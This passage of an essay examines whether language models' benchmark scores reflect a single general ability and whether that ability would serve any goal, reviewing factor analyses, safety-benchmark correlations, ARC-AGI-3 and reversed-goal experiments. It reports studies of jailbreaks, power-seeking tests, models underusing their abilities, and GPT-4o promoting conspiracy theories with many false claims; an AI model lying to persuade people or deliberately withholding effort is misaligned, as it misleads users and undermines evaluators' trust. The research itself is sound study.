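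The general factor in the second case is money, much as it was total study time in Anna's class. Unlike the tests in Thomson's sampling model, which share some of their elements, the skills here have nothing in common except the developer paying for them.

We could test which world we are in by training a model further on mathematics alone and checking whether its coding improves, as it would only in the deep world. The difference also affects forecasts of harm. Few customers ask for a model that deceives them, but in the deep world a model would get better at deception anyway as its general ability rose. In the contingent world, it would improve only if training for some other purpose, such as negotiation, happened to exercise that skill.

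### A second component that tracks one company

Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind its Capabilities Index, using only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance. The benchmarks that contributed most to it all had positive weights of similar size, from 0.19 for the hardest FrontierMath problems to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

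The second component was only borderline significant compared with random data. It had positive weights on agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out multi-step work such as operating a computer, and negative weights on video, visual physics and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst who saw the weights recognized the pattern as Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five highest-scoring models on the component were Claude models, and the five lowest were from OpenAI.

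Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect, which is mild evidence for the contingent world. Epoch AI sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialized training material, including practice environments for particular industries. In the deep world, most of that spending would be unnecessary. But training on one industry's tasks might also improve performance on tasks in other industries, in which case the spending would be compatible with a broad ability.

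Epoch AI could have exaggerated the company pattern when it filled in missing scores. It estimated each one from the five most similar models, which for a Claude model are often other Claude models. The component matches what the public knows about Anthropic's priorities, so the method probably didn't create the whole pattern. Even if the component is entirely real, it is much smaller than the first. The extreme version of the deep world is wrong if developers can give their models lasting strengths and weaknesses, but a milder version, with one large ability and some specialization, fits these data well.

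### Comparing models of the same age

In a group of five-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds, vocabulary would correlate strongly with shoe size because both increase with age. Spearman corrected his class rankings for age for this reason. Release date can similarly make language models' scores rise together, because a model released in 2025 beats one released in 2020 at nearly everything.

Krakauer measured how much of the general factor comes from scores rising with release date, using 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks. Only 19 of the models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in those models' scores. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time, which explained between 47%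 and 72% of the variance, and kept only how far each model scored above or below the line. These differences still correlated positively in all ten pairs of benchmarks, and their first component accounted for 77% of the variance.

With five tests, a 90% share implies a mean correlation of about 0.87, and a 77% share implies 0.71. The variance two typical benchmarks have in common therefore falls from about three-quarters to one-half. Some of the remaining common variance could still be a time effect, because progress on benchmarks is rarely linear, and any curvature several benchmarks share would keep their residuals correlated.

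This result rules out the simplest version of the shoe-size explanation, but it doesn't favour either of Epoch AI's worlds. Developers who release models in the same month can have very different budgets, so the contingent world also predicts positive correlations among models of the same age.

Krakauer then removed the first component. Seven of the ten correlations between the residuals were negative, with a mean of −0.24. He concludes that, apart from the general component, different kinds of capability trade off against each other.

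Removing the first component guarantees a negative mean correlation among the five residuals, so the negative mean is not evidence of a trade-off. The removal forces a weighted sum of the residuals to be zero for every model, and the five weights here are almost equal. If the residuals have similar variances, their mean correlation is about −1/4, by the same algebra as for the no-free-lunch theorem.

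The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate science still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and coding at 0.53, while school arithmetic and graduate science correlated at −0.80. When Krakauer removed only the time trend, that last pair correlated at +0.47, so models that were good at school arithmetic for their release date tended to be good at graduate science too. The −0.80 therefore reflects a weaker relationship than the other pairs have, rather than a severe trade-off between the two subjects.

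### The claimed decline after September 2024

Krakauer reports that the general factor rose and then fell. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance peaked at 92% in 2023 and early 2024, then fell to 80% and finally to 64% after September 2024. He links the fall to the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, and to companies taking different approaches.

The 64% figure comes from four models. With that few models, a correlation of 0.43, the mean for that period, has a 95% interval from about −0.9 to 0.98. Krakauer says this period has too little data to confirm a second dimension, and his significance tests found no second component in any group large enough to test.

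His better evidence is an earlier fall, from 92% to 77% on the five core benchmarks, between two periods with seven models each. Models within a period came out only months apart, so he argues that the models had really diverged and that the passage of time can't explain the difference. He may be right, but seven models is very few, and average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the periods, so saturation could have weakened the correlations even if the models hadn't specialized.

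Later data don't show the general factor disappearing. On a July 2026 leaderboard of twelve benchmarks, the mean correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first principal component explained 79% of the variance. These figures mix models of different ages and aren't directly comparable with Krakauer's, but they would be surprising if the factor had been collapsing since 2024.

### Two tests that disagree about economic benchmarks

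Those July 2026 figures come from *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), a study of benchmarks that imitate paid work. The leaderboard's operator, Artificial Analysis, runs every model under the same conditions, so the scores don't depend on what companies choose to publish. Four of the twelve benchmarks were economic, including GDPval, a set of tasks from professional jobs. Ninety-six model configurations had scores on all twelve. They represent 89 distinct models, since some models were tested with different settings for how long they reason.

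Earlier studies could check whether a general factor really measured model size, meaning the number of parameters. Companies no longer publish this number for most leading models, so Zhu used release date instead. Date explained about half the variance in the first factor. Adjusting every benchmark for date lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop ran from −5 to 33 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no drop. Also adjusting for training compute, where estimates were available, didn't increase the drop.

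Zhu had fixed the hypotheses in advance and reports that the drop was 14.9 points, just short of the threshold of 15. With one row per distinct model, the drop was 24.1 points, which clears the threshold. Because the result depends on how one counts models, neither number is very reliable.

Zhu then tested in two ways whether the economic benchmarks measure something that the others don't.

- *The structural test.* If paid work needs a distinct ability, the four economic benchmarks should form their own factor after the adjustment for date. They didn't. The standard criterion kept only one factor for all twelve.
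- *The predictive test.* Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the hidden economic scores, and a set of three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically reliable.

The tests give different results because their standards are very different. To count as a factor in a sample this small, a second dimension would have needed an eigenvalue of 1.57, but its actual eigenvalue was 0.91. A dimension can fall well short of that threshold and still improve predictions slightly. The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, so the extra structure isn't specific to paid work. With prediction methods based on decision trees, the advantage reversed.

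For a forecaster, the 77% matters more than the extra four points, because it means a model's average on the other eleven benchmarks predicts its score on a hidden economic benchmark quite well. But those eleven included the other three economic benchmarks. Hiding all four at once would have been a harder and more relevant test of step 3, and Zhu acknowledges not having run it.

### Separating size from ability

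Zhu modelled the date adjustment on Kearns's 2025 thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, which removes the effect of model size. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Kearns analysed how 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard scored on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. The sets range from film recommendations to keeping track of shuffled objects.

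The mean correlation between the tests was 0.64. Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicted each score from the model's number of parameters, then correlated the residuals. The mean correlation fell to 0.48. The largest eigenvalue fell by only a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34, so most of the general dimension remained after accounting for model size.

Kearns concludes that the general factor is illusory and best explained as a proxy for language model size. A conventional factor analysis gave one dominant factor with 72% of the common variance. Kearns's own statistical model, in which size influences the abilities directly, gave two large factors, with 41% and 36%, and a third with 14%.

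The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the new model also converted the scores to a different scale, which stretches out differences near the top and bottom. Kearns ran a version with the new scale but without size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the common variance. The dominant factor therefore split when the scale changed, whether or not the model included size. This shows how easily a reasonable technical choice can turn a "dominant" factor into several, but it doesn't show that the factor is real.

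The thesis also tests how well scores can be predicted. Kearns hid each set of questions in turn and estimated the models' abilities from the other eighteen sets. Kearns then used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how those abilities related to the hidden scores, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average error was 3.56 using size alone, 1.47 using principal components and 1.16 using Kearns's model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, and about 70% of that difference came from a single set of questions about sequences of events.

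Predicting a model's score from its size alone produces a much larger error than predicting it from the model's other scores, which suggests that the general factor is more than a proxy for size. Training data and methods presumably account for some of the difference, as they did in Hardy and colleagues' analysis of the same leaderboard.

| Study | What it removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
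| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | Number of parameters | Mean correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |

All three estimates moved in the same direction, and a substantial general dimension remained each time. But removing the effect of size or date can also remove part of the ability being measured, as it would if larger models are better because size gives them more of a single ability.

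The effect of model size is also evidence against the strictest version of the contingent world, in which each improvement needs its own separate work. Size predicted some of the variance in scores on all 19 of Kearns's tests, from 12% on a logic puzzle about liars to 52% on a test of humorous names. A single change, making the model larger, therefore seems to help with many unrelated tasks. This evidence isn't quite conclusive, because developers usually train larger models on more data, which covers more subjects.

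### Abilities that every model has, or none does

The ADeLe Team, which developed an alternative method of evaluating AI, says factor studies conflict mainly because the population of models keeps changing and most test batteries are too narrow. If every model in a generation has an ability, or none does, that ability can't produce a factor, just as colour vision can't in a group where everyone sees normally. As an example of a narrow battery, the team points to Epoch AI's analysis, which used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

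Language models can have only one to three underlying capabilities and still have "jagged" abilities, with surprising failures next to impressive successes. Jaggedness is a difference between a model's performance on different tasks. If every model does very well on exams and very badly on the same picture puzzles, each one is jagged, but the differences between models could still have a single dimension.

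Adding people to the sample makes some of these shared weaknesses visible. Most people score almost perfectly on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles and little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single index can't place people above models on one benchmark and below them on the other. A 2026 extension of Epoch's index therefore replaced its single scale with four and included nine levels of human performance, from average people to committees of experts. The four scales roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. In late August 2026, the best models were above every human level in scientific knowledge but below the experts at abstract puzzles.

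The finding of four scales isn't well established. Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks had scores, and repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of scales until the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed some of the human levels differently. The data do clearly show that a single scale can't describe both people and models. A general factor found among models alone may therefore be a poor guide to performance on tasks that people find easy.

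The ADeLe Team propose choosing the capabilities first instead of extracting them from correlations. They list 18, including attention, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of different sciences, and rate how much of each a question demands. They use a model's results on rated questions to build a profile of its abilities, then use the profile to predict whether it will answer a new question correctly. Across 15 models, the average AUC was about 0.82 for new questions from familiar tasks and 0.80 for questions from tasks left out of the analysis, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

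Predictions hardly got worse on unseen tasks, which gives some support to a limited version of step 3. But the result supports a profile of many abilities, not one ability. The method also works partly by identifying questions that are hard for any model, and the unseen tasks were all ones that people had chosen to test.

### Safety scores that go their own way

Some scores barely follow the general component. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for such scores among AI safety benchmarks. They calculated the first principal component of 26 chat models' scores on twelve capability benchmarks. This component accounted for 70.8% of the variance. They then correlated the models' scores on it with their scores on each safety benchmark. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had a mean correlation of 0.675 with one another.

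Two tests of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with the component. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Both tests correlated about as strongly with the computing power used to train the models. Ren and colleagues conclude that such tests largely measure capability, since people prefer answers from smarter assistants.

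Other safety benchmarks were far less dependent on capability. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses a group of them as "safetywashing-proof" tests:

- MACHIAVELLI, which records power-seeking and harmful choices in text adventure games
- a test of sycophancy, or repeating back whatever answer the user prefers
- three sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its own rules
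- several tests of social bias

Most of these benchmarks had very low correlations with each other, except for the three jailbreak tests, so they didn't form a second general factor. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found a similar pattern in 56 benchmarks. Capability benchmarks for the same concept ranked models consistently, but benchmarks meant to measure refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero with others for the same concept. A test that barely correlates with others of its kind can't be expected to correlate well with capability either.

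How strongly capability correlates with safety also depends on which models are sampled. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.45 between capability and a measure of misalignment among 21 models. Adding 19 newer models weakened the correlation to −0.16. Among models from the same company, it was positive for some companies and negative for others, and the average was close to zero. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as hacking, found a correlation of only 0.10 between general capability and safety.

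Most of these tests record what a model does, not how well it could do it, so their results are weak evidence against step 4, even though skill at exams doesn't seem to carry over to harmful behaviour. A model that could write excellent malware and one that could barely write a working program would get the same perfect score if both refused every harmful request. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, 11 of the 22 models with jailbreak scores refused everything. The correlations between intelligence and crime had the same flaw.

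The results are therefore also weak evidence about whether we are in the deep or the contingent world. Developers train refusal directly and can choose how much of it they want, so refusal would vary independently of capability in either world. The results do show that a high general score is a poor reason to expect a model to behave safely.

### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

Epoch AI suggested testing the deep world by finding an unusual benchmark that models hadn't trained on and checking whether scores on it followed the general component. But it noted that outsiders don't know what models have seen in training, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual. Benchmarks that the best models fail also get the most attention, which makes them a biased sample.

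ARC-AGI-3 is one of the closest things to such a benchmark. It is a set of puzzle games on a coloured grid, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones in harder ways. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, emphasizes that players must discover both the rules and the objective by experimenting. Official scores come from games the organizers keep off the public internet. People can solve all of them, but the best model scored 0.50% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions.

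In March, ARC-AGI-3 looked like strong evidence that models lacked an ability that people have, regardless of their scores on other benchmarks. That gap mostly closed within six months, so it can't support a claim about a permanent limit. But the rise in scores also exaggerates how much the models changed, for two reasons.

The scoring is very steep. *Schema* (2026) explains that a model's score on a level depends on the square of its efficiency, which is the number of actions a person needed divided by the number the model used. Later levels also count for more, so in a game with six levels the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21. A model that finishes only the first two levels, using twice as many actions as a person, gets (1 + 2) × ¼ out of 21, or 3.6%. Finishing all six levels at the same efficiency raises its score to 25%, and then matching the person's efficiency raises it to 100%.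 A moderate improvement in understanding the games could produce both gains.

The other reason is the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember. The standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after every action and keeps only its visible notes and a limited record of the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when the company let it keep its reasoning and summarize its history. With a similar harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games.

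OpenAI has an interest in blaming low scores on the harness, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra also found that the harness had a large effect on scores. The comparison between March and September avoids most of this problem because it uses the same harness. But some of the gain may be specific to that harness. ARC Prize noticed that GPT-6 Astra wrote unusually precise notes, in a compact code that recorded objects, rules and plans, and good notes help more when the harness discards everything else after each move.

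In the deep world, the rise has a simple explanation. The general ability increased steadily, but ARC-AGI-3 was too hard for any model until that ability reached a certain level. The steep scoring then turned a modest gain in ability into a huge gain in score. While every model scored near zero, the benchmark couldn't correlate with anything, so its apparent independence from the general factor was a floor effect. ARC Prize's description of the games fits this account fairly well. ARC Prize says that once the best models understand how a game works, they usually play it about as efficiently as people do.

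The rise could also have happened in the contingent world. The benchmark was famous, and 25 of its games were public, so a developer could have built thousands of similar games and trained a model on them. The private games would then be new examples of a kind of task the model had already practiced. The model would only have learned one more kind of task out of many, whereas I. J. Good's machine would have to surpass people at every intellectual activity. The results don't show whether any developer trained a model this way.

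We therefore can't tell from the speed of the rise which explanation is right. Better evidence would be scores from models whose developers hadn't trained them on similar games, or a simultaneous jump on an unrelated test that developers hadn't focused on. For now, ARC-AGI-3 supports step 3 within a limited range, since GPT-6 Astra could work out games that nobody had shown it. On the harness that preserved its reasoning, it used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize doesn't claim that the model has general intelligence, and notes that the games are small, predictable and closed-ended, unlike most of the real world.

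The hidden objectives also bring the benchmark closer to step 4 than an ordinary exam is, because a player has to discover a different goal in each game instead of always answering questions correctly. But people designed these goals for other people to discover, so a good player can succeed by guessing what a puzzle designer would probably want. If the goals were arbitrary, finding them by trial and error would be hopeless, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. The player also gets points only for winning, never for losing as efficiently as possible.

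## Experiments that change the goal and keep the domain

A chess rating measures how well a program plays to win, but it is very weak evidence of how well the program could lose on purpose, because every rated game has the same aim. Step 4 of the argument from test scores to harmful goals is that the capacity behind the scores would serve any goal equally well, after adjusting for the goal's difficulty. To test this, researchers have to change the goal and keep the domain the same, which few have done. The closest experiments reverse the winning conditions of games or ask a model to persuade people of opposite conclusions.

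### One board, two goals

*Game Arena* (2026) is a benchmark in which language models compete at games. In the chess part, each pair of models plays 40 games, and each model plays white in 20 of them, which cancels the advantage of moving first. The goal is to win whichever colour a model plays, so a high score could come from a broad understanding of chess or from habits that help only with winning.

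Telling the models to lose wouldn't be enough to separate these explanations, because a model in *Game Arena* can lose just by repeatedly proposing illegal moves. A fair test would use two goals of similar difficulty, or measure how hard each one is, and change only the sentence that states the goal. With results from many models, researchers could then check whether the models that do best at one goal also do best at the other. As in the two-box game, the correlation would be positive if the models differ mainly in a skill that serves both goals, and negative if they differ mainly in habits that help with one goal and hurt with the other.

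Nim comes close to this ideal. Two players take turns removing stones from piles, as many as they like from one pile at a time. Whoever takes the last stone wins under normal play and loses under misère play. *Word Subtraction Games* (2026), a paper on a related family of games, notes that the legal moves are the same under both conventions.

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) uses misère Nim with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 stones, from which the second player can force a win. The same is true under normal play, so a misère test and a normal-play test that both start from these piles would be well matched.

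The best moves are also the same until near the end. Suppose the piles have 1, 1 and 3 stones. A player who wants the last stone should take all three from the big pile, which leaves one stone for each player. A player who wants to avoid the last stone should take only two, which leaves three single stones, so the opponent has to take the last one. A model that had memorized moves from the usual game would take three and lose.

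If a model does worse at the changed goal, it may lack the skill, but researchers would first have to rule out some other explanations:

| Other explanation for a lower score | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The wording is unfamiliar | Describe both versions in new words and keep the games the same |
| The model misunderstands the changed instruction | Ask it to apply the instruction in a very simple case |
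| The model refuses | Count refusals separately from failed attempts |
| The model makes less effort | Measure its skill on each part of the task and compare |

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making* includes versions of Nim that would help with the first check. In one, four light bulbs replace the piles, players dim a bulb instead of removing stones, and whoever switches off the last light loses. If normal Nim with light bulbs were as hard for a model as misère Nim with stones, unfamiliarity could explain the whole drop.

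### New rules, same goal

The best-known experiments with altered tasks change the rules but keep the goal. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) compared models on ordinary tasks and on versions with one assumption changed. For instance, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, where the procedure is the same except that each column carries at nine instead of ten. In both cases, the goal is to give the correct sum.

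There were eleven such tasks, and *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) lists GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 among the models tested. The models did substantially worse on the altered versions, though usually better than chance. Separate checks tested whether they understood the new rule, and GPT-4 usually passed, so misunderstanding can't explain most of its drop. According to the survey, the models had some abstract skill but often relied on narrow procedures that didn't transfer easily.

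These models are more than three years old, so the size of the drop isn't a guide to current ones. The experiment is relevant to step 3, whether ability extends to unfamiliar tasks, but not to whether a model could pursue the opposite aim, because the models weren't asked to give wrong sums.

Even a change that should make no difference can affect a model's answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) asked language models to evaluate chess positions, then mirrored the positions or swapped the colours. A correct evaluator would give matching answers, but every model often gave evaluations more than 300 centipawns apart, roughly the value of a knight. A model that does worse after a change of goal might therefore have done worse after any rewording.

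Some game variants change the rules and the goal together. In giveaway chess, players try to lose all their pieces, but they also have to capture whenever they can, which ordinary chess doesn't require. A model could play it badly because of either change. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a more useful set of games, with ordinary checkers, a version with a changed rule, and a version with changed goals. Comparing all three would help separate the effects of the two changes.

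### Reversed instructions and reversed winners

Older language models often pursued the usual goal even when the prompt reversed it. *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022) gave models the same test items with an ordinary instruction and with its negation. Larger models tended to do worse on the negated version because they treated the two instructions as the same.

Larger models generally do better on ordinary instructions, so scores on the ordinary and negated versions would have tended to correlate negatively. But as in the true-or-false exam, both versions require the same knowledge. The models probably had that knowledge but didn't apply the word "not", so the result is more about whether they follow an instruction than about the range of goals their knowledge could serve.

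*Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) reports the closest recent test with games. Alam showed 14 models pictures of 300 different final positions from each of Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect Four, Reversi, and Dots and Boxes. A prompt stated either the usual winning condition or its reverse, and the model had to name the winner or the loser. In reversed Tic-Tac-Toe, for example, the player with three in a row loses.

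The two questions are almost equally difficult, because the winner under one rule is the loser under the other, and both questions can be answered from the same evidence on the same board. There were no draws, so a model that guessed would be right half the time.

On average, the models were right 67.1% of the time under the usual rules and 52.5% under the reversed ones. The gap was largest for Dots and Boxes, at 73.8% against 50.0%. Thirteen of the 14 models did worse under the reversed rules, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better, with 71.7% against 66.8% under the usual rules.

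A score far below 50% is more revealing than one near it, because a model couldn't get so many answers wrong by guessing. Molmo2-4B, a small model, scored 71.7% on ordinary Dots and Boxes and 22.7% on the reversed game. It must often have read the board well enough to find the usual winner, and then named that player despite the prompt.

Alam then replaced "winner" and "loser" with the made-up tags KAP and POM:

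| Version | Usual rule | Reversed rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 67.1% | 52.5% | 14.6 points |
| Made-up tags | 65.4% | 63.1% | 2.3 points |
| Made-up tags, defined as good and bad outcomes | 66.2% | 53.5% | 12.7 points |
| Ordinary words, with step-by-step reasoning | 85.0% | 74.1% | 10.9 points |
| Made-up tags, with step-by-step reasoning | 84.8% | 84.1% | 0.7 points |

The models could evidently apply the reversed condition when the wording wasn't associated with the usual one. Most of the original gap therefore comes from familiarity, and counting it as a lack of ability would underestimate what the models can do with a reversed goal.

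Alam's results also give a rough version of the correlation that step 4 requires. With the ordinary wording, the 14 models' average scores under the usual and reversed rules correlate at 0.66. The correlation is positive, as step 4 predicts, but its 95% interval runs from 0.20 to 0.88, and several of the models come from the same families. Without the two OpenAI models, the correlation falls to 0.35, which is compatible with no relationship in a sample of twelve.

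The test is also limited in a way that adding more models would not fix, because the models only judged who had won and never played a move. Their goal was always to answer correctly, whichever player the rule favoured. A model must be able to recognize a reversed win to pursue one, but a spectator who can tell who lost a chess game may not know how to lose one against a determined opponent.

In some studies based on economic games, the models make the choices themselves. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (2024) describes a 2023 study in which researchers told models to value equality, the common interest, their own interest or altruism. The models followed the instruction to be altruistic least consistently, and the researchers concluded that the models struggled with less common preferences.

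Picking the option that gives another player the most money takes no more arithmetic than picking the option that gives oneself the most. Training could have made some kinds of choice more familiar to the models, or made the models less likely to comply with some instructions, and either would produce the same result. The result is therefore not evidence that the models' reasoning serves selfish goals better.

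### When models don't use their full ability

A model can also fail at a goal because it doesn't use the skills it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far models use their abilities towards a goal that someone gives them. Their formula is:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

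Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average, and a model that fully used its measuring skill would average 17 cm. If the model's towers average 16.5 cm, it has gained 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm over chance, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A score of 1 means the model fully used its ability, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A model with poor measuring skill can still score 1 if it does as well as that skill allows.

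The difficult part is working out what full use of ability would achieve. Everitt and colleagues did this by testing the parts of each task separately:

1. They asked a model to estimate the height of a single block from noisy measurements, which it could repeat as often as it liked, and recorded its errors.
2. They simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest.
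3. They compared the simulated towers with the ones the model built when measuring was only the first part of the job.

The experiment had four main tasks. The first was to build the tall tower. In the second, the model knew the blocks' heights and had to divide them into two towers that were as equal as possible. In the third, it also had to build the two towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. The fourth added the noisy measurements to the third. Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted the tasks with three, four or five blocks.

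Most models didn't fully use their abilities. They all took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and carried on building. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring.

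Goal-directedness and task performance diverged in both directions. No model built the two equal towers perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high goal-directedness on that task because they did nearly as well as their separate skills allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose what to build.

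The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat but didn't bring out its full ability. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse.

The models tested date from early 2025, and newer ones may be more thorough. The experiments measured effort towards an assigned goal, so they don't show whether the models would put the same effort into an opposite one. Everitt and colleagues note that they considered only the goal in the prompt, and that training may have given the models competing aims, such as finishing quickly or keeping answers short.

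Still, researchers could adapt the method to test step 4 by asking the same models to build the shortest possible tower from the same blocks. Measurement errors are proportional to height, so short blocks are slightly easier to measure, but the formula would adjust for this by comparing each result with what the model could have achieved. If a model had the same separate skills for both tasks but scored 0.9 for tall towers and 0.5 for short ones, something other than a lack of skill would explain the lower score.

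*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives another reason to control for difficulty. When the study changed an agent's surroundings but kept the task equally hard, the agent's performance held up. Performance did vary with difficulty, and irrelevant cues that looked like goals also affected it. If a reversed-goal test left such cues in place, perhaps by keeping the usual target visible, researchers could mistake distraction for inability.

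### Arguing for either side

Persuasion is a better test than these games in one respect, because the opposite goal is often just as natural. People argue for and against most policies, and experimenters can assign a model either side.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison of AI and human persuasion. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The AI changed opinions more than every group of humans did. Its lead was 8.2 percentage points over ordinary members of the public, 5.9 over professional canvassers and 4.6 over elite debaters, who included four world champions.

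The AI was ahead on all ten positions, each on a different topic, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. This is limited evidence that its skill doesn't depend on what it argues for, because each topic had only one assigned position and the AI was never tested on the other side. The debaters had also chosen the positions they expected to argue most persuasively. The variation in the AI's lead could come from humans finding some positions easier than others.

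The AI's lead probably comes from the number of claims it makes, which gives some reason to expect the lead whichever side it argues. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to human speeds and message lengths, they made about 12, and their lead over the debaters disappeared, though the debaters had also been coached by then. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variance in persuasive effect between the groups in the experiments, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. A model that persuades this way could presumably produce many claims for the opposite position too, especially if the claims didn't have to be true.

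In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had participants describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a conversation in which the model argued for or against it. The topic, audience and model were comparable, and only the direction of the instruction differed.

In the experiment with the standard version of GPT-4o, which had 814 participants, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9 points. The difference of about one point wasn't statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 3.6 points in favour of debunking to 1.7 points in favour of promotion. The model attempted to persuade in 97% of conversations when told to promote the theory and 99% when told to debunk it.

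Of the experiments here, this one is the strongest evidence for step 4. The two goals were direct opposites, and success at both was measured by people's beliefs. The same model did about equally well at each, even though fact-checking rated about nine in ten of the theories as false.

However, GPT-4o used different means for the two goals. Its instructions allowed lying, and about 23% of its checkable claims were false when it promoted a theory, compared with 4.5% when it argued against one. In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments. Debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but promotion raised it by only 4.6.

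This second result is compatible with goal-neutrality, which allows some goals to be harder than others. It is harder for anyone to argue convincingly for a false theory without saying anything false, so the instruction made one goal harder and left the other much as it was. The result is more useful as evidence that a developer could make one kind of persuasion less effective without losing the other than as evidence against neutrality.

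A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. That result concerns obedience alone, like the refusals in the safety benchmarks.

Costello and colleagues' main result is also narrower than step 4. It shows that one model was, on average, about as persuasive when promoting as when debunking. To show that power for both goals rises with general scores, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with many models and check whether those with higher benchmark scores were better at both promoting and debunking. Even with 40 unrelated models, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.70.

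In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their opinions on 300 subjective questions, many of them moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which every model gave consistent answers. The models then debated each other and argued for both positions, with a weaker language model as the judge. The models were more persuasive when they defended the position that matched their earlier opinion.

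This could mean that a model argues more persuasively for its own opinions, that those positions were easier to defend, or that the judge already agreed with them, since language models often give similar answers to moral questions. The first explanation is less convincing because another model, when it compared pairs of arguments outside the debate, rated the ones that went against the debater's opinion as higher in quality, particularly in clarity and relevance.

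Carro and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence against neutrality. A stronger experiment would use human judges with a range of opinions and measure their leanings before the debate. If models were still less persuasive when arguing against their own measured opinions, they would be arguing equally difficult positions with unequal skill.

Even if a model could argue both sides of a debate equally well, that would establish only a small part of step 4. People often promote and debunk theories, and models have seen many examples of both. The experiments don't test a goal that nobody has pursued in writing, such as getting someone to use as many seven-letter words as possible without noticing.

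### An attack nobody assigned

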